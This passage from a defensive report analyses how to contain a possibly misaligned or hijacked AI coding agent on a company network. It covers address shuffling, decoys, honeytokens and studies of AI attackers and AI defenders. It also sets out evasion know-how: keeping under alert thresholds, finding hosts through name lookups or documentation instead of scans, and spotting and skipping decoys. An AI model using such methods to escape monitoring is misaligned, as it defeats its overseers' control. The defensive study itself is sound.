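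Any host whose current virtual address is in that set moves immediately. Li calls this a soft mutation. A hard mutation also moves every host after a fixed time, 10 seconds by default, whether or not anyone is scanning.

Li tested the design on a simulated network with three switches and eight hosts. No suitable public data on network scans existed, so Li wrote a program to simulate scans and collected 30,000 records for each scanning strategy, using 80% for training and the rest for testing. A scanner that switched between strategies found fewer hosts under this design than on a static network or under FRVM or random host mutation. Against purely random scanning, the design did about as well as random host mutation, as expected, since random scanning has no pattern to predict.

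Each prediction took about 1.1 milliseconds, while Li puts the usual time between probes at around 100 milliseconds. Variation in network delay rose by less than 10%, and bandwidth fell by about 3% during scans. At two probes per second, the network lost one packet while a switch was replacing an old rule with a new one.

The test scans came from the same program as the training scans, so the results may be worse against an unfamiliar scanner. The larger problem for containing an agent is that the predictions depend on probes to unused addresses. An agent that looks up names it finds in documentation sends no such probes, so it triggers no soft mutations. An agent that does scan might send extra probes to make hosts move more often, which would give the controller more work.

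### Operating costs

Cho and colleagues cite a survey of cyber defense experts that compared 39 moving target techniques. Randomizing the memory layout or the instruction set ranked best for cost-effectiveness, and randomizing the network ranked worst. The survey measured effectiveness only by how much work a technique causes an attacker, but the practical burden of randomizing a network helps explain its low ranking.

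Ending open connections whenever an address changes makes backups and large downloads fail, but keeping them open also preserves an intruder's connections. DNS involves a similar trade-off, because short lifetimes for replies produce many more lookups, while long ones leave clients with expired addresses.

The central controller can also become overloaded. FRVM needs a rule for every service, so a network of 200 hosts with four services each needs 800 entries, while a static network would need 200. Green and colleagues point out that switches refer unfamiliar traffic to the controller, so attackers can cause an outage by sending enough of it. MacFarland and Shue, in *The SDN Shuffle*, found that earlier network designs either scaled poorly or could not protect public servers that ordinary clients use.

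Random host mutation needs at least twice as many unused addresses as the hosts move through. Li gives 32 addresses per host as a typical minimum, so 200 hosts would move through 6,400 addresses and need 12,800 unused ones. The largest private address range easily has room for that, but a subnet with 256 addresses is far too small. In tests by Al-Shaer and colleagues, assigning ranges to 300 moving hosts took between 88 and 109 seconds, and the solver failed when they tightened the limit on routing table size. In their simulation of 10,000 hosts, new routes took up to almost four minutes to spread.

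Firewall rules that name IP addresses also need constant updates. Al-Shaer and colleagues suggest that firewalls in front of the gateways accept all traffic to the unused address space and that the gateways discard anything not meant for an active address. This is simple, but a faulty gateway would then expose hosts that the firewall used to protect. Microsegmentation rules based on identity would probably work better in a network whose addresses keep changing.

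Debugging becomes harder because an address in a log may have belonged to several machines during the day. To find out which one caused an error, an administrator needs the exact time of the error and a history of address assignments. Frequent restarts cause similar confusion, and Sheriff and colleagues expect them to trigger false alarms in ordinary monitoring software.

### Access to the central mapping

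Administrators need a tool that translates virtual addresses into real ones, and a company might well give the same tool to an AI agent that investigates faults. If the agent can download the whole translation table, it gets a more complete map of the moving hosts than a scan would provide. The company could instead record each query and let the agent look up only the addresses in its current fault report.

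The software that makes the changes is sensitive too. An attacker who took over FRVM's controller could see every mapping and redirect traffic. Random host mutation spreads the work among gateways, but each gateway has the shared key and can calculate the current address of every moving host in the network. Taking over one gateway could therefore reveal all these addresses, and changing them again would not help until the controller issued a new key that the attacker could not obtain.

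## How much movement slows a search

Repeatedly changing a host's address at most doubles the average time an agent needs to find the host by guessing. Movement is more useful when the attack that follows takes longer than the time between changes. Even then, an agent that can keep trying will probably succeed unless someone notices its failed attempts.

### Guessing one address

Suppose the payroll database has one of $N$ possible addresses, and the coding agent tries them one by one until it gets a reply. If the database stays where it is, the agent can rule out each address it has tried. After $k$ different probes, its chance of having found the database is

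$$F_{\text{static}} = \frac{k}{N}$$

Now suppose the database moves to a random address before every probe. Ruling out addresses no longer helps, because the database may have moved to one that the agent has already tried. Each probe misses with probability $1 - 1/N$, so the chance of at least one hit in $k$ probes is

$$F_{\text{moving}} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^k$$

After sending $N$ probes, as many as there are addresses, the agent is certain to have found a static database but has only about a 63% chance of having found a moving one. Sharma and colleagues, who used these formulas to evaluate FRVM, point out the resulting 37% miss rate.

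Movement makes almost no difference against smaller scans. Sharma and colleagues calculate that FRVM protects 90.5% of hosts from a scanner that covers a tenth of the addresses, but 90% would escape the same scan if nothing moved, so movement adds only half a percentage point. Al-Shaer and colleagues report that random host mutation can protect 40% to 90% of a network's hosts from scanning, which should also be compared with the share that would escape on a static network.

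The average number of probes shows the same limit. A static database is equally likely to be anywhere in the agent's search order, so the agent needs $(N+1)/2$ probes on average. Against a moving database, every probe has the same $1/N$ chance of success, so the agent needs $N$ probes on average.

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) derived this result for memory addresses in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*. They attacked a web server on which address-space layout randomization had placed the code they needed at one of 65,536 positions. Their program found the position in 216 seconds on average. Choosing a new position after every guess would have raised the expected number of guesses from 32,768 to 65,536, the same increase as adding one bit of randomness.

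On a network with 65,536 addresses, an agent that sends 1,000 probes a second would find a static host in about 33 seconds on average and a constantly moving one in about 66. On a subnet with 256 addresses, it would find the static host in about an eighth of a second and the moving one in about a quarter.

Few networks could change addresses 1,000 times a second. If the host instead moves after every $m$ probes, where $m$ is no larger than $N$, the agent can rule out addresses until the next move and then has to start again. The average number of probes is then

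$$N - \frac{m-1}{2}$$

For 65,536 addresses and 1,000 probes a second, this gives:

| Time between address changes | Average time to find the host |
|---|---|
| No changes | 32.8 seconds |
| 1 minute | 35.5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 60.5 seconds |
| One probe | 65.5 seconds |

### Searching for several hosts

An agent may not care which host it finds. If $n$ hosts would serve its purpose, its chance of finding at least one in $k$ probes is

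$$F_{\text{static}} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-n}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}} \qquad F_{\text{moving}} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^k$$

The fraction on the left is the share of sets of $k$ addresses that contain none of the $n$ hosts. On average, the agent finds its first host after $(N+1)/(n+1)$ probes if the hosts are static and after $N/n$ if they move before every probe. With 200 suitable hosts among 65,536 addresses, these averages are 326 and 328. Movement doubles the average search when only one host is suitable but barely lengthens it when 200 are.

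Movement slows an agent more when it has to find every host. Finding all of five hosts among 65,536 addresses would take about 55,000 probes on average if the hosts were static and about 150,000 if they moved before every probe. When few hosts are left to find, the agent has to keep searching addresses that it could have ruled out on a static network.

In *Analysis of network address shuffling as a moving target defense*, Carroll, Crouse and colleagues (2014) built probability models that vary the network size, number of vulnerable systems, number of addresses scanned and shuffling frequency. They checked the results with simulations and recorded traffic. They found shuffling acceptable if a large address space contains only a few vulnerable systems, although it burdens legitimate users. The formulas above suggest why both conditions matter. Movement can nearly double the search when few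 systems are vulnerable, and in a large address space this adds a useful amount of time.

*Effectiveness of Port Hopping as a Moving Target Defense* (2014) applies a similar model to services that keep changing their port number and reaches a more favourable conclusion. But a host has only about 65,000 ports, so an agent sending 1,000 probes a second would find a constantly hopping service in about 66 seconds on average.

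### Very large address spaces

A standard subnet under IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, has $2^{64}$ addresses. At 1,000 probes a second, finding one static host by guessing would take about 290 million years on average. Moving the host before every probe would raise this to about 580 million years, which adds no practical value because the address space is so sparsely occupied that the host is already safe from guessing.

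Much smaller spaces may be enough. Shacham and colleagues consider 40 random bits sufficient to rule out guessing over a network, because such a large attack would probably be noticed. At 1,000 probes a second, the average search would take about 17 years.

These figures assume random addresses. If an administrator numbers the hosts 1, 2, 3 and so on, an agent that tries low numbers first will find them almost immediately. The figures also don't apply if an agent reads an address in a log, and movement is then useful even in a huge address space. Shacham and colleagues likewise acknowledge that frequent changes can limit the damage when a memory layout leaks.

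### Addresses that expire during an attack

Suppose an agent has found an address and needs time $T$ to complete its attack. The address changes every $P$, and the agent finds it at a random moment between two changes. The attack succeeds only if at least $T$ remains before the next change, which has probability

$$S = 1 - \frac{T}{P}$$

If $T$ is longer than $P$, the probability is zero. The table compares an attacker who needs four hours with two faster ones. The times are illustrative.

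| Time needed for the attack | Changes every hour | Every 10 minutes | Every 2 minutes | Every minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | 98.3% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 seconds | 99.9% | 99.2% | 95.8% | 91.7% |

Hourly changes would stop the slow attacker but hardly affect the one who needs 60 seconds. To cut that attacker's chance roughly in half, the company would have to change addresses every two minutes, 30 times as often. To do the same against the five-second attacker, it would have to change them every 10 seconds.

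The right value of $T$ depends on what an address change interrupts. If a change closes existing connections, the agent has to finish the whole attack before the next change. Random host mutation keeps existing connections open, so the agent only has to connect before the address changes. An agent that reads an address and connects a tenth of a second later would succeed 99.8% of the time even if the address changed every minute.

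Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026), in *MTD-Playground*, use the same formula for a small simulated company network that changes the routes between hosts instead of their addresses. Their attacker needs three seconds to scan and five to exploit what it finds. It has to do this twice, to get from a web server to an application server and from there to a database. They assume that the two steps are independent, so they square the chance for one step:

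| Route changes | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 seconds | 20% | 4% |
| Every 20 seconds | 60% | 36% |
| Every 30 seconds | 73% | 54% |

In another scenario, the attacker tricks the web server into forwarding requests to the application server, which removes one of the steps. With changes every 10 seconds, this raises the attacker's chance of success from 4% to 20%. Farhad and colleagues ran attacks on the simulated network, but these success rates come from the formula, not from counting successful attacks.

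The 4% figure also applies only if the attacker gets one try at each step. Farhad and colleagues separately estimate that if the attacker rescans after each failure, changing routes every 10 seconds lengthens the two-step attack from 63 seconds to 311. An attacker with a 4% chance of success on a single run could therefore still expect to reach the database in about five minutes.

A regular timetable also helps an agent that notices when an address changes, because the agent can find the new address and start its attack immediately. If the attack takes 60 seconds and the address changes every two minutes, the agent has enough time as long as it finds the new address within a minute.

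Connell, Pham and Philip (2018), in *Analysis of Concurrent Moving Target Defenses*, avoided this by making changes at random times. With exponentially distributed intervals, the time since the last change reveals nothing about when the next will come. If $P$ is now the average interval, an address survives an attack of length $T$ with probability

$$S = e^{-T/P}$$

Connell and colleagues tested this with a scripted attack that took 28 seconds, running 500 trials at each setting. With address changes every 120, 60 and 30 seconds on average, the attack succeeded in 78%, 64% and 40% of trials. The formula gives 79%, 63% and 39%. Nobody could use the service during a change, which took nearly 10 seconds, so it was available 92%, 82% and 74% of the time at the three settings.

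Connell and colleagues also tried switching among three web server programs, only one of which had the flaw that the script exploited. Switching every 120 seconds on average cut the attack's success rate to 21% and kept the service available more than 99% of the time. Much of this gain came from the diversity of programs, because the vulnerable one ran only about a third of the time. They concluded that the drawbacks of address changes outweighed the benefits in this setting. When the script had six machines to attack instead of one, it took over at least one of them in 86% of trials, even though all six were switching programs.

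### Failed attempts and detection

An agent whose attack fails can usually look up or search for the new address and try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and the company detects and stops the agent after a failed attempt with probability $q$. The agent gets another try only if it fails and escapes detection, which has probability $(1-s)(1-q)$. Adding up its chances over all possible attempts gives

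$$s + s(1-s)(1-q) + s(1-s)^2(1-q)^2 + \dots = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)q}$$

If address changes make half of all attempts fail and the company catches one failure in five, then $s = 0.5$ and $q = 0.2$, and the agent has an 83% chance of eventually succeeding. If the company never notices a failure, the agent is certain to succeed eventually, however small $s$ is.

An agent's chance of eventually succeeding depends heavily on detection. With the 4% chance per attempt from Farhad and colleagues, the agent eventually succeeds 17% of the time if the company catches 20% of failures, but 81% of the time if it catches only 1%. The formula assumes that the company stops the agent as soon as it catches a failure. If an alert waits until morning, the agent can keep trying all night.

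Movement can make failed connection attempts easier to spot, because a connection to an expired address is suspicious. But legitimate programs with outdated DNS replies also use expired addresses. Blocking every program that tries one will interrupt ordinary work, while waiting for repeated failures gives an attacker more tries.

Shacham and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit such a threshold. If a monitor reacts to ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute. At that rate, their attack on the web server would take about two and a half days instead of 216 seconds. Shutting the server down after each crash would stop the guessing but also let anyone take the server offline. Blocking the source doesn't help if the guesses come from thousands of hijacked computers. Blocking should work better against an agent confined to one machine, since all its attempts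 come from the same place.

Some intruders have to remain in a system for hours or days, for example to collect data as it arrives. Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, model a server that switches between different configurations, such as operating systems. Each switch removes the intruder, who has to break in again and risks detection every time. The intruder's chance of lasting long enough is

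$$a = \left(1 - (1-e)^o\right)(1-p)^i, \qquad i = \frac{c}{h} \cdot \frac{o}{2}$$

Here $o$ is the number of configurations, $e$ is the chance that the intruder has an exploit for any given configuration, and $p$ is the chance of detection at each break-in. The number of break-ins $i$ depends on the length of the operation $c$, the time between switches $h$, and $o$.

Suppose the operation lasts 24 hours, the server switches every hour, $e$ is 10% and $p$ is 2%. The intruder's chance of success is 7.8% with one configuration, 12.2% with five and 5.8% with ten. Adding configurations makes it more likely that the intruder can exploit at least one of them, so a server with a few configurations can be less secure than a server with one. With more configurations, the added risk of detection outweighs this effect.

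### Attacks that movement does not affect

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) ask how much a defense gains by randomizing a system repeatedly instead of once. In their model, a service has a flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. The defender runs the service with a secret random key, which might determine its memory layout, and the attack works only if the attacker knows enough about the key. A moving defense replaces the key from time to time, and the attack fails if the key changes while the attacker is still probing or carrying out the exploit.

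They divide attacks into five classes. Their examples concern programs, but each class has a counterpart on a network:

- Circumvention attacks don't depend on whatever the defender randomizes. Changing a program's memory layout does nothing against an attacker who types database commands into a badly written web form. Similarly, changing the issue tracker's address does not stop the coding agent from misusing the tracker through its normal interface. Movement gives no advantage here.
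- Deputy attacks get the system to apply the secret key on the attacker's behalf. An agent can do the same on a network by looking up a host's name, since the reply contains the current address. It can also send requests through a server that already knows where the host is. Movement again gives no advantage.
- Brute force attacks try one key after another, as a scanner tries addresses, and movement at most doubles the time they take. Attackers may also shorten the search. Placing 127 instructions that do nothing in front of malicious code gives it about 128 possible starting points, which removes up to seven bits of randomness. On a network, 128 hosts with the same flaw have the same effect.
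- Probing attacks use one request to learn about the key and another to exploit it. Software can build the exploit automatically, so the gap may last only as long as two round trips across the network. An agent that gets a reply from a host can attack it just as quickly. Only extremely frequent changes would help.
- Incremental attacks have to learn the key piece by piece. Movement can help substantially, because each change forces the attacker to start again.

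Evans and colleagues illustrate the last class with a four-byte key that an attacker can work out one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values. If the key never changes, the attacker needs at most 1,024 probes, and about 514 on average. If it changes after every 100 probes, the attacker has to find all four bytes between two changes. The chance of doing so is

$$\frac{\binom{100}{4}}{256^4} \approx 0.0009$$

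The attack then takes about 110,000 probes on average, over 200 times as many. Evans and colleagues still call changes at this rate ineffective, and an attacking program that sends 1,000 probes a second would need less than two minutes. If the key changed after every four probes, the same attack would take more than six months. Evans and colleagues report that software can replace similar keys every 100 milliseconds, or once per 100 probes at that speed, which slows the protected program by 14% on average.

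Finding and taking over several hosts in turn is something like an incremental attack, but address changes may not make an agent start again, because a new address doesn't remove it from a host it already controls. To undo the agent's progress, the company would also have to restart the host or end the agent's connections.

Evans and colleagues explain that when a defender combines two kinds of randomization, the search spaces multiply only if the attacker can't test each one separately. Suppose a service has a random address among 65,536 and a random port among about as many. If the host ignores probes to all its other ports, the agent has to guess the right combination out of about 4.3 billion. At 1,000 probes a second, this would take about 25 days on average even if nothing moved. But if the host answers probes to closed ports with a reset, the agent can find the address first and then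 the port, in about 66 seconds altogether.

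## Decoys that waste an intruder's effort and raise alarms

A decoy is a fake host, service, credential or file that legitimate users have no reason to touch. Almost any contact with a decoy is therefore suspicious, which makes an agent that keeps retrying easier to notice. Decoys also use up time that the agent could have spent on real systems.

Defenders have used decoy computers, called honeypots, since at least the 1980s, according to *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025). A low-interaction honeypot simulates a few responses, so it is safe and takes few resources to run, but it is fairly easy to recognise. A high-interaction honeypot is usually a real system. It is more convincing, but it takes more resources to run and is riskier if an intruder takes it over.

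Decoys can also be data, known as honeytokens. *Deception Techniques In Computer Security* (Han, Kheir and Balzarotti, 2018) traces the term to 2003 and gives fake credentials as an example. The company with the coding agent could put a fake payroll password in the old configuration file. No program needs this password, so an attempt to use it shows that someone has read the file. OpenAI's deception-based tripwires use a similar idea. A honeytoken can catch an agent that learns about systems by reading, while a decoy host at an unused address mainly catches agents that scan.

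### The odds of touching a decoy

Suppose the agent is looking for the payroll database among $d$ decoys that look just like it, and tries them all in random order. The real database is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so the agent touches a decoy first with probability

$$\frac{d}{d+1}$$

With nine decoys, this is 90%. An agent that scans the whole subnet before choosing a target touches every decoy.

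The odds are worse for the company if the agent can recognise decoys. Suppose it recognises each one with probability $r$ and skips it without setting off an alarm. If $k$ decoys come before the real database, the agent avoids them all with probability $r^k$, and $k$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $d$. The chance that the agent touches at least one decoy before it reaches the database is therefore

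$$1 - \frac{1 - r^{d+1}}{(d+1)(1-r)}$$

If the agent recognises 80% of decoys, nine decoys catch it only about 55% of the time. The company would need 49 to get back to 90%.

An agent that has identified a decoy can record its address and avoid it, but the record becomes outdated if the company moves decoys and real hosts to new addresses together. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to IP Address* models this combination of decoys and changing addresses as a contest in which the intruder must work out whether each address belongs to a real machine or a decoy.

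Decoys also work well with network hiding. If the real services don't respond to unauthorized clients but the decoys do, every reply to an unauthorized scan comes from a decoy. However, an agent that knows about this arrangement could conclude that anything that replies is fake.

### Professional red teams

The main evidence on human intruders comes from the Tularosa study, in which more than 130 professional red teamers attacked a simulated company network. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues describe the design in *The Tularosa study* and believe the study is the largest of its kind on professional red teamers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the attacks by 123 of the 139 participants.

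Each participant worked alone for a day on a private copy of the network, which had 50 real machines. Like an AI agent at work, they started inside the network, with instructions saying they already had a foothold. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, two of which also faced 50 decoys. They warned one group with decoys and one without that there might be deception on the network. The simple decoys answered scans much as real machines did, but every exploit against them failed.

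One measure of progress was the number of alerts from attacks on real machines with EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit. The averages per participant were:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 50 decoys | 2.9 | 0.9 |

The warning made almost no difference to this measure without decoys. Decoys and a warning together cut these attacks by more than three quarters.

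Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. A likely reason is that, by the formulas, an intruder who picks five machines at random from equal numbers of decoys and real ones has only a 3% chance of missing every decoy. Decoy addresses appeared in 52% of the commands that contained an address. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

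Participants who were warned about deception set off their first decoy alert sooner, after 12 minutes on average compared with 21 minutes for those who were not warned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning prompted them to look for the deception. This suggests that a company doesn't have to keep the existence of its decoys secret, at least from human intruders.

Real intruders may behave differently. The participants faced no consequences for getting caught, and more than half said their normal assignments last a week or longer. Some of the effect also seems to have come from confusion and frustration, which may not affect an AI agent the same way.

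### AI attackers and fixed decoys

*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for testing attackers and decoys on emulated networks. An attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in 2 of 10 trials without decoys. In 30 trials with decoys, 10 for each of three strategies, it stole nothing and sent about 90% of its commands to the decoys.

This is an early result with an old model that usually failed even without decoys. An attacker with a one-in-five chance of success would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time by luck. Thirty failures are harder to explain by luck, but the comparison still depends on two successes.

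Singer and colleagues also tested scripted attackers. Fixed decoys delayed these attackers but rarely stopped them, because the scripts were fast enough to explore every path. Decoys worked much better when the defense could detect contact with them and respond. On a network modelled on the one breached at the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, one script achieved 86% of its goals despite 10 decoy hosts and 50 fake credentials. When the defense also monitored each host's system calls for contact with the decoys, the script achieved only 3%.

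Decoys did little against an attacker that already knew the network. The same kind of layered defense caused a 49% delay for a script that imitated the Equifax intruders, but a delay of less than 3% for one that already knew the layout. The better-informed script did not touch a decoy until it had taken all the data. A coding agent that has read the company's documentation has a similar advantage. On another emulated network, planting false information about the layout slowed an informed attacker by 55% on average. A company could try this by adding decoys to its wiki and configuration files, although they might also mislead its employees.

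A decoy's placement matters even on a single server. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small language model access to a mock records service with a debugging page that leaked a real key. In both sessions with decoys, the model found the key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy.

Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the service in 60 sessions with an even smaller model. The model stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak in place and in none of the 20 with the leak removed. It also failed in all 20 sessions where a fake key replaced the real one, and in 19 of those the service identified the attacker and cut off its access.

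### Decoys that change during an attack

Advanced agents often see through fixed decoys after a while. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six common deception methods on six models and found that the decoys influenced fewer than a fifth of the attackers' first 20 steps on average. The paper also presents a system that builds a fake computer as the attacker explores it. If the attacker opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one, perhaps with the address of a fake database and a password for it. A separate program keeps the details consistent, so the attacker sees the same file if it comes back.

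Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare with four attacking models on 15 web applications. About half of the attackers' tool calls went to the fake computer, and no model successfully attacked the real target in three tries at each application. But the attackers could reach the real application throughout, so its safety depended on them continuing to go after the fake computer instead.

### Moving an attacker to a copy

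Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, a study from November 2026, avoid this dependence by moving the attacker to an isolated copy of the application. The defense works as follows:

1. Before any attack, two agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 plan the defense. One reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places where an attack is likely. The other designs fake pages, fake credentials and hints that lead to them.
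2. A router watches each client's requests. It marks a client as suspect if its traffic looks like an attack or it requests many pages that don't exist.
3. The router confirms a client as an attacker if it touches a decoy, uses a fake credential, or sends attack code to one of the places on the list.
4. The router sends every new request from a confirmed attacker to the copy, which contains a fake secret. If the attacker then develops a working exploit, it breaks into the copy.

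The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that real intruders adopted within weeks of its release in July 2026. Roh and colleagues planned 300 runs, of which 288 were valid. An extended version of the defense added stricter router rules and a language model that created more decoys during the attack. The attackers compromised the real application in this many tasks:

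| Attacker and tasks | No defense | Planned decoys | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers used observations of Opus 4.8 on the first 40 tasks to design the decoys, so the results for ARTEX on new tasks are a fairer test. Each attacker tried each task only once per version. Nine of the 40 tasks had no valid ARTEX run with the planned decoys. On the 30 tasks that ARTEX had compromised without a defense and that had a valid run with the planned decoys, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still extends to about 12%.

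In about half of its valid runs against the planned decoys, ARTEX developed a working exploit that succeeded only on the copy. The remaining risk is that an attack succeeds before the router confirms the attacker. On the original tasks, confirmation took a median of six requests and 27 seconds. In two of the 31 valid runs, ARTEX sent attack code to the real application before confirmation, though none of it worked. The planning agents had listed the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. With the other 17, the defense relied on the attacker touching a decoy or attacking a different listed place first. An agent that already knew the flaw could skip that exploration.

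It is also unclear how much of the protection came from the decoys. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the planned decoys, the router confirmed the attacker because the attacker sent attack code to a listed place, which an ordinary detector might also have caught. Roh and colleagues didn't test a version that blocked confirmed attackers, so the results don't show that a copy protects the application better than blocking.

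Unlike a block, a decoy copy can still mislead an attacker. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs with decoys, while Opus 4.8 never did so in 80 runs.

On a company network, the router would have to determine which requests come from the same agent. The experiment made this easy by giving the attacker its own connection. An agent that switched accounts or addresses could start again as a new client. The router also never moves a client back, so an employee wrongly confirmed as an attacker would keep working on the copy. A test program that followed links like an ordinary visitor was never confirmed as an attacker in 117 runs, but it didn't log in, search or upload files.

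### Attackers that expect decoys

*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, September 2026) tested how much an AI attacker gains from knowing about decoys. It compared two versions of the same attacker, one with information about known honeypots in its prompt and one without. Across 1,544 attack reports with three models, the attacker correctly identified 19% of honeypots without the information and 97% with it. The attacker rarely mistook a real service for a honeypot, with a false alarm rate of 0.7%.

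The attackers in this study identified the honeypots after scanning and probing them, by which time a decoy that raises an alarm at first contact would already have done so. Recognising decoys therefore helps an attacker save time more than it helps the attacker avoid detection. An attacker that could avoid every decoy it recognised without touching it would nearly defeat a small set of decoys. With nine decoys and one real target, the chance of touching a decoy first would fall from 88% to about 12%.

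The honeypots in the study were also well-known open-source programs, and researchers have published ways to recognise them. Decoys that a company builds itself may be harder to spot. Fake passwords could be harder still to spot, since the simplest way for an agent to check a password is to use it.

An intruder who recognises a decoy may attack it. Cordeiro and colleagues found flaws that let an attacker disable one honeypot and falsify what another reported. A company should therefore isolate its decoys from real systems and check from outside that they still work.

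### Turning an alarm into a response

An alarm limits an agent only if someone or something acts on it. The Tularosa study had no defenders, so participants who set off thousands of alerts could carry on all day.

A fixed rule can respond to a decoy's alarm faster than a person, and it doesn't need a language model to interpret the alarm. In a single run of a cloud test by Ghifiardi, an attacker logged in to a decoy with a valid key, and the system automatically revoked the attacker's access. It refused the attacker's next request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while another client completed all 100 of its requests.

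AI agents weaken the assumption that legitimate users never touch decoys. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page, chose the fake key it found there and lost its access. If the coding agent tries the fake payroll password, it may be misaligned or hijacked, or it may be trying too hard to fix a bug. The company has reason to stop it in each case, but should investigate before assuming an attack. Ghifiardi's system suspends access for 15 minutes, which limits the harm from a mistake.

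Alarms from ordinary host and network monitoring usually need more interpretation than alarms from decoys. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) had language models investigate such monitoring alarms on one of Perry's emulated networks. After an alarm, a defending agent could search a limited set of logs and then submit a report in a fixed format. A separate program checked the report and could block a network connection only if the report was complete and requested an action on an approved list. A confused or manipulated model therefore could not make arbitrary changes to the network.

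The defenders contained a scripted attack in 13 of 18 trials. In those trials, the attacker infected one host and stole no files. In the other five, it infected seven hosts and stole four files. Four of these five trials failed because the model analysed the attack but did not submit its final report in the required format. In the fifth, the model submitted a valid report but did not confirm an attack. GPT-5.2, the most capable of the three models, succeeded in all six of its trials, while GPT-4o mini succeeded in two of six.

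The successful defenders took between 26 and 76 seconds to block the attacker, counted from the first prompt to the model. These times exclude the delay between the start of the attack and the alarm, and an attack that takes only five seconds would be over before the block. Barbieri and colleagues also ran no trials without an attack, so it is unknown how often these defenders would block legitimate work.

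## Tests against human attackers

Nobody got through a software-defined perimeter in four public contests, but a hired red team reached its target in every run of a detailed test of segmentation. The results probably differ mainly because the contest entrants started with no keys, while the red team had keys that worked on every machine. An AI agent with a broad login is closer to the red team's position. Most tests of changing addresses are old or use scripted attacks, so the case for this defense rests largely on calculations.

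### Contests on software-defined perimeters

The Cloud Security Alliance held its four contests between 2014 and 2016. In the first, entrants received the IP addresses of a file server and the components guarding it, and a reference system for planning their attack. The server ran in a public cloud with no other protection. The prize was a trip to two hacking conferences in Las Vegas, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Software Defined Perimeter (SDP) Yet To Be Hacked* (2014).

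The second contest ran for four weeks from 18 September 2014 and offered $10,000 to the first person to capture the information on the server. People from more than 100 countries took part. In the first 14 days the system dropped 2.9 billion packets, and the Cloud Security Alliance (2014) counted no successful authorization packets, certificate exchanges or user logins. Security Buyer's *Cloud Security Alliance to Host Third Software Defined Perimeter (SDP) Hackathon* reported that the third contest, in 2015, offered $10,000 for getting into an account whose password the organisers supplied. The Cloud Security Alliance (2016) ran the fourth with the telecoms company Verizon and the perimeter vendor Vidder. In June 2016, Route Fifty's *Software-defined perimeter security for cloud-based infrastructures* called the design "impregnable".

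The organisers had an interest in this result because the Cloud Security Alliance was promoting its own specification. Vidder's technology chief also co-chaired the working group behind that specification, according to the alliance's *Software Defined Perimeter (SDP) Prevailing after Hackathon Kickoff* (2014).

The packet count is also modest. Over 14 days, 2.9 billion packets is about 2,400 a second, which three scanners sending 1,000 probes a second each would exceed. Even if every packet had carried a random guess at a 128-bit key, the chance that one was right would have been less than one in $10^{29}$. The contests are reasonable evidence that the software had no obvious flaw that let people in without a key, but a $10,000 prize may not have attracted people capable of finding a subtle one.

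The alliance said that the first contest simulated an "insider attack" because entrants knew the addresses. Those entrants were like an agent that has read a configuration file but has no key, such as the coding agent trying to connect to a hidden payroll database. Most insiders also have a working login. The third contest came closer to a real insider attack by giving entrants a password, but a software-defined perimeter also checks for an authorization packet and a certificate. An agent on an employee's enrolled laptop may be able to use the password, packet and certificate.

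### Segmented and flat networks

*Efficacy of Micro-Segmentation* (2020), by the security firm Bishop Fox, compares segmented networks with a flat one. Illumio, which sells segmentation software, paid for the test and built the networks, most of which had about 100 machines. Bishop Fox's professional testers started on a jump host, a machine from which administrators log in to others, and found SSH keys there that gave full administrator rights on every machine.

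The testers' goal was to find a database of fake personal data, and the main measure was how long they took to reach it. Active testing lasted from 23 March to 8 April 2020. The testers did not know the segmentation rules in advance. After each round, Illumio rebuilt the network with new addresses so that the testers could not reuse what they had learned about particular machines.

| Segmentation | Time to reach the data | Blocked connections | Share of all connections |
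|---|---|---|---|
| None, first run | 4 hours | 0 | 0% |
| None, second run | 30 minutes | 0 | 0% |
| Production separate from development | 1 hour 30 minutes | 16,902 | 0.2% |
| Each application separate | 2 hours 15 minutes | 64,033 | 0.5% |
| Each tier of each application separate | 4 hours 45 minutes | 181,772 | 97% |

A tier here is a group of machines with the same role, such as web servers or databases. Between tiers, the strictest policy allowed only administrators' logins and the connections that the application needed.

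Under the three policies, the attacks took 3, 4.5 and 9.5 times as long as in the second flat run, which Bishop Fox uses as its baseline because the testers knew what to look for by then. Bishop Fox reports these as increases of 300%, 450% and 950%, but the correct figures are 200%, 350% and 850%. These effects are large, but each comes from a single run by the same team. Experience with the network made an eightfold difference between the two flat runs, nearly as much as the strictest policy did. The testers had that experience in every segmented run, so a newcomer would probably have needed longer.

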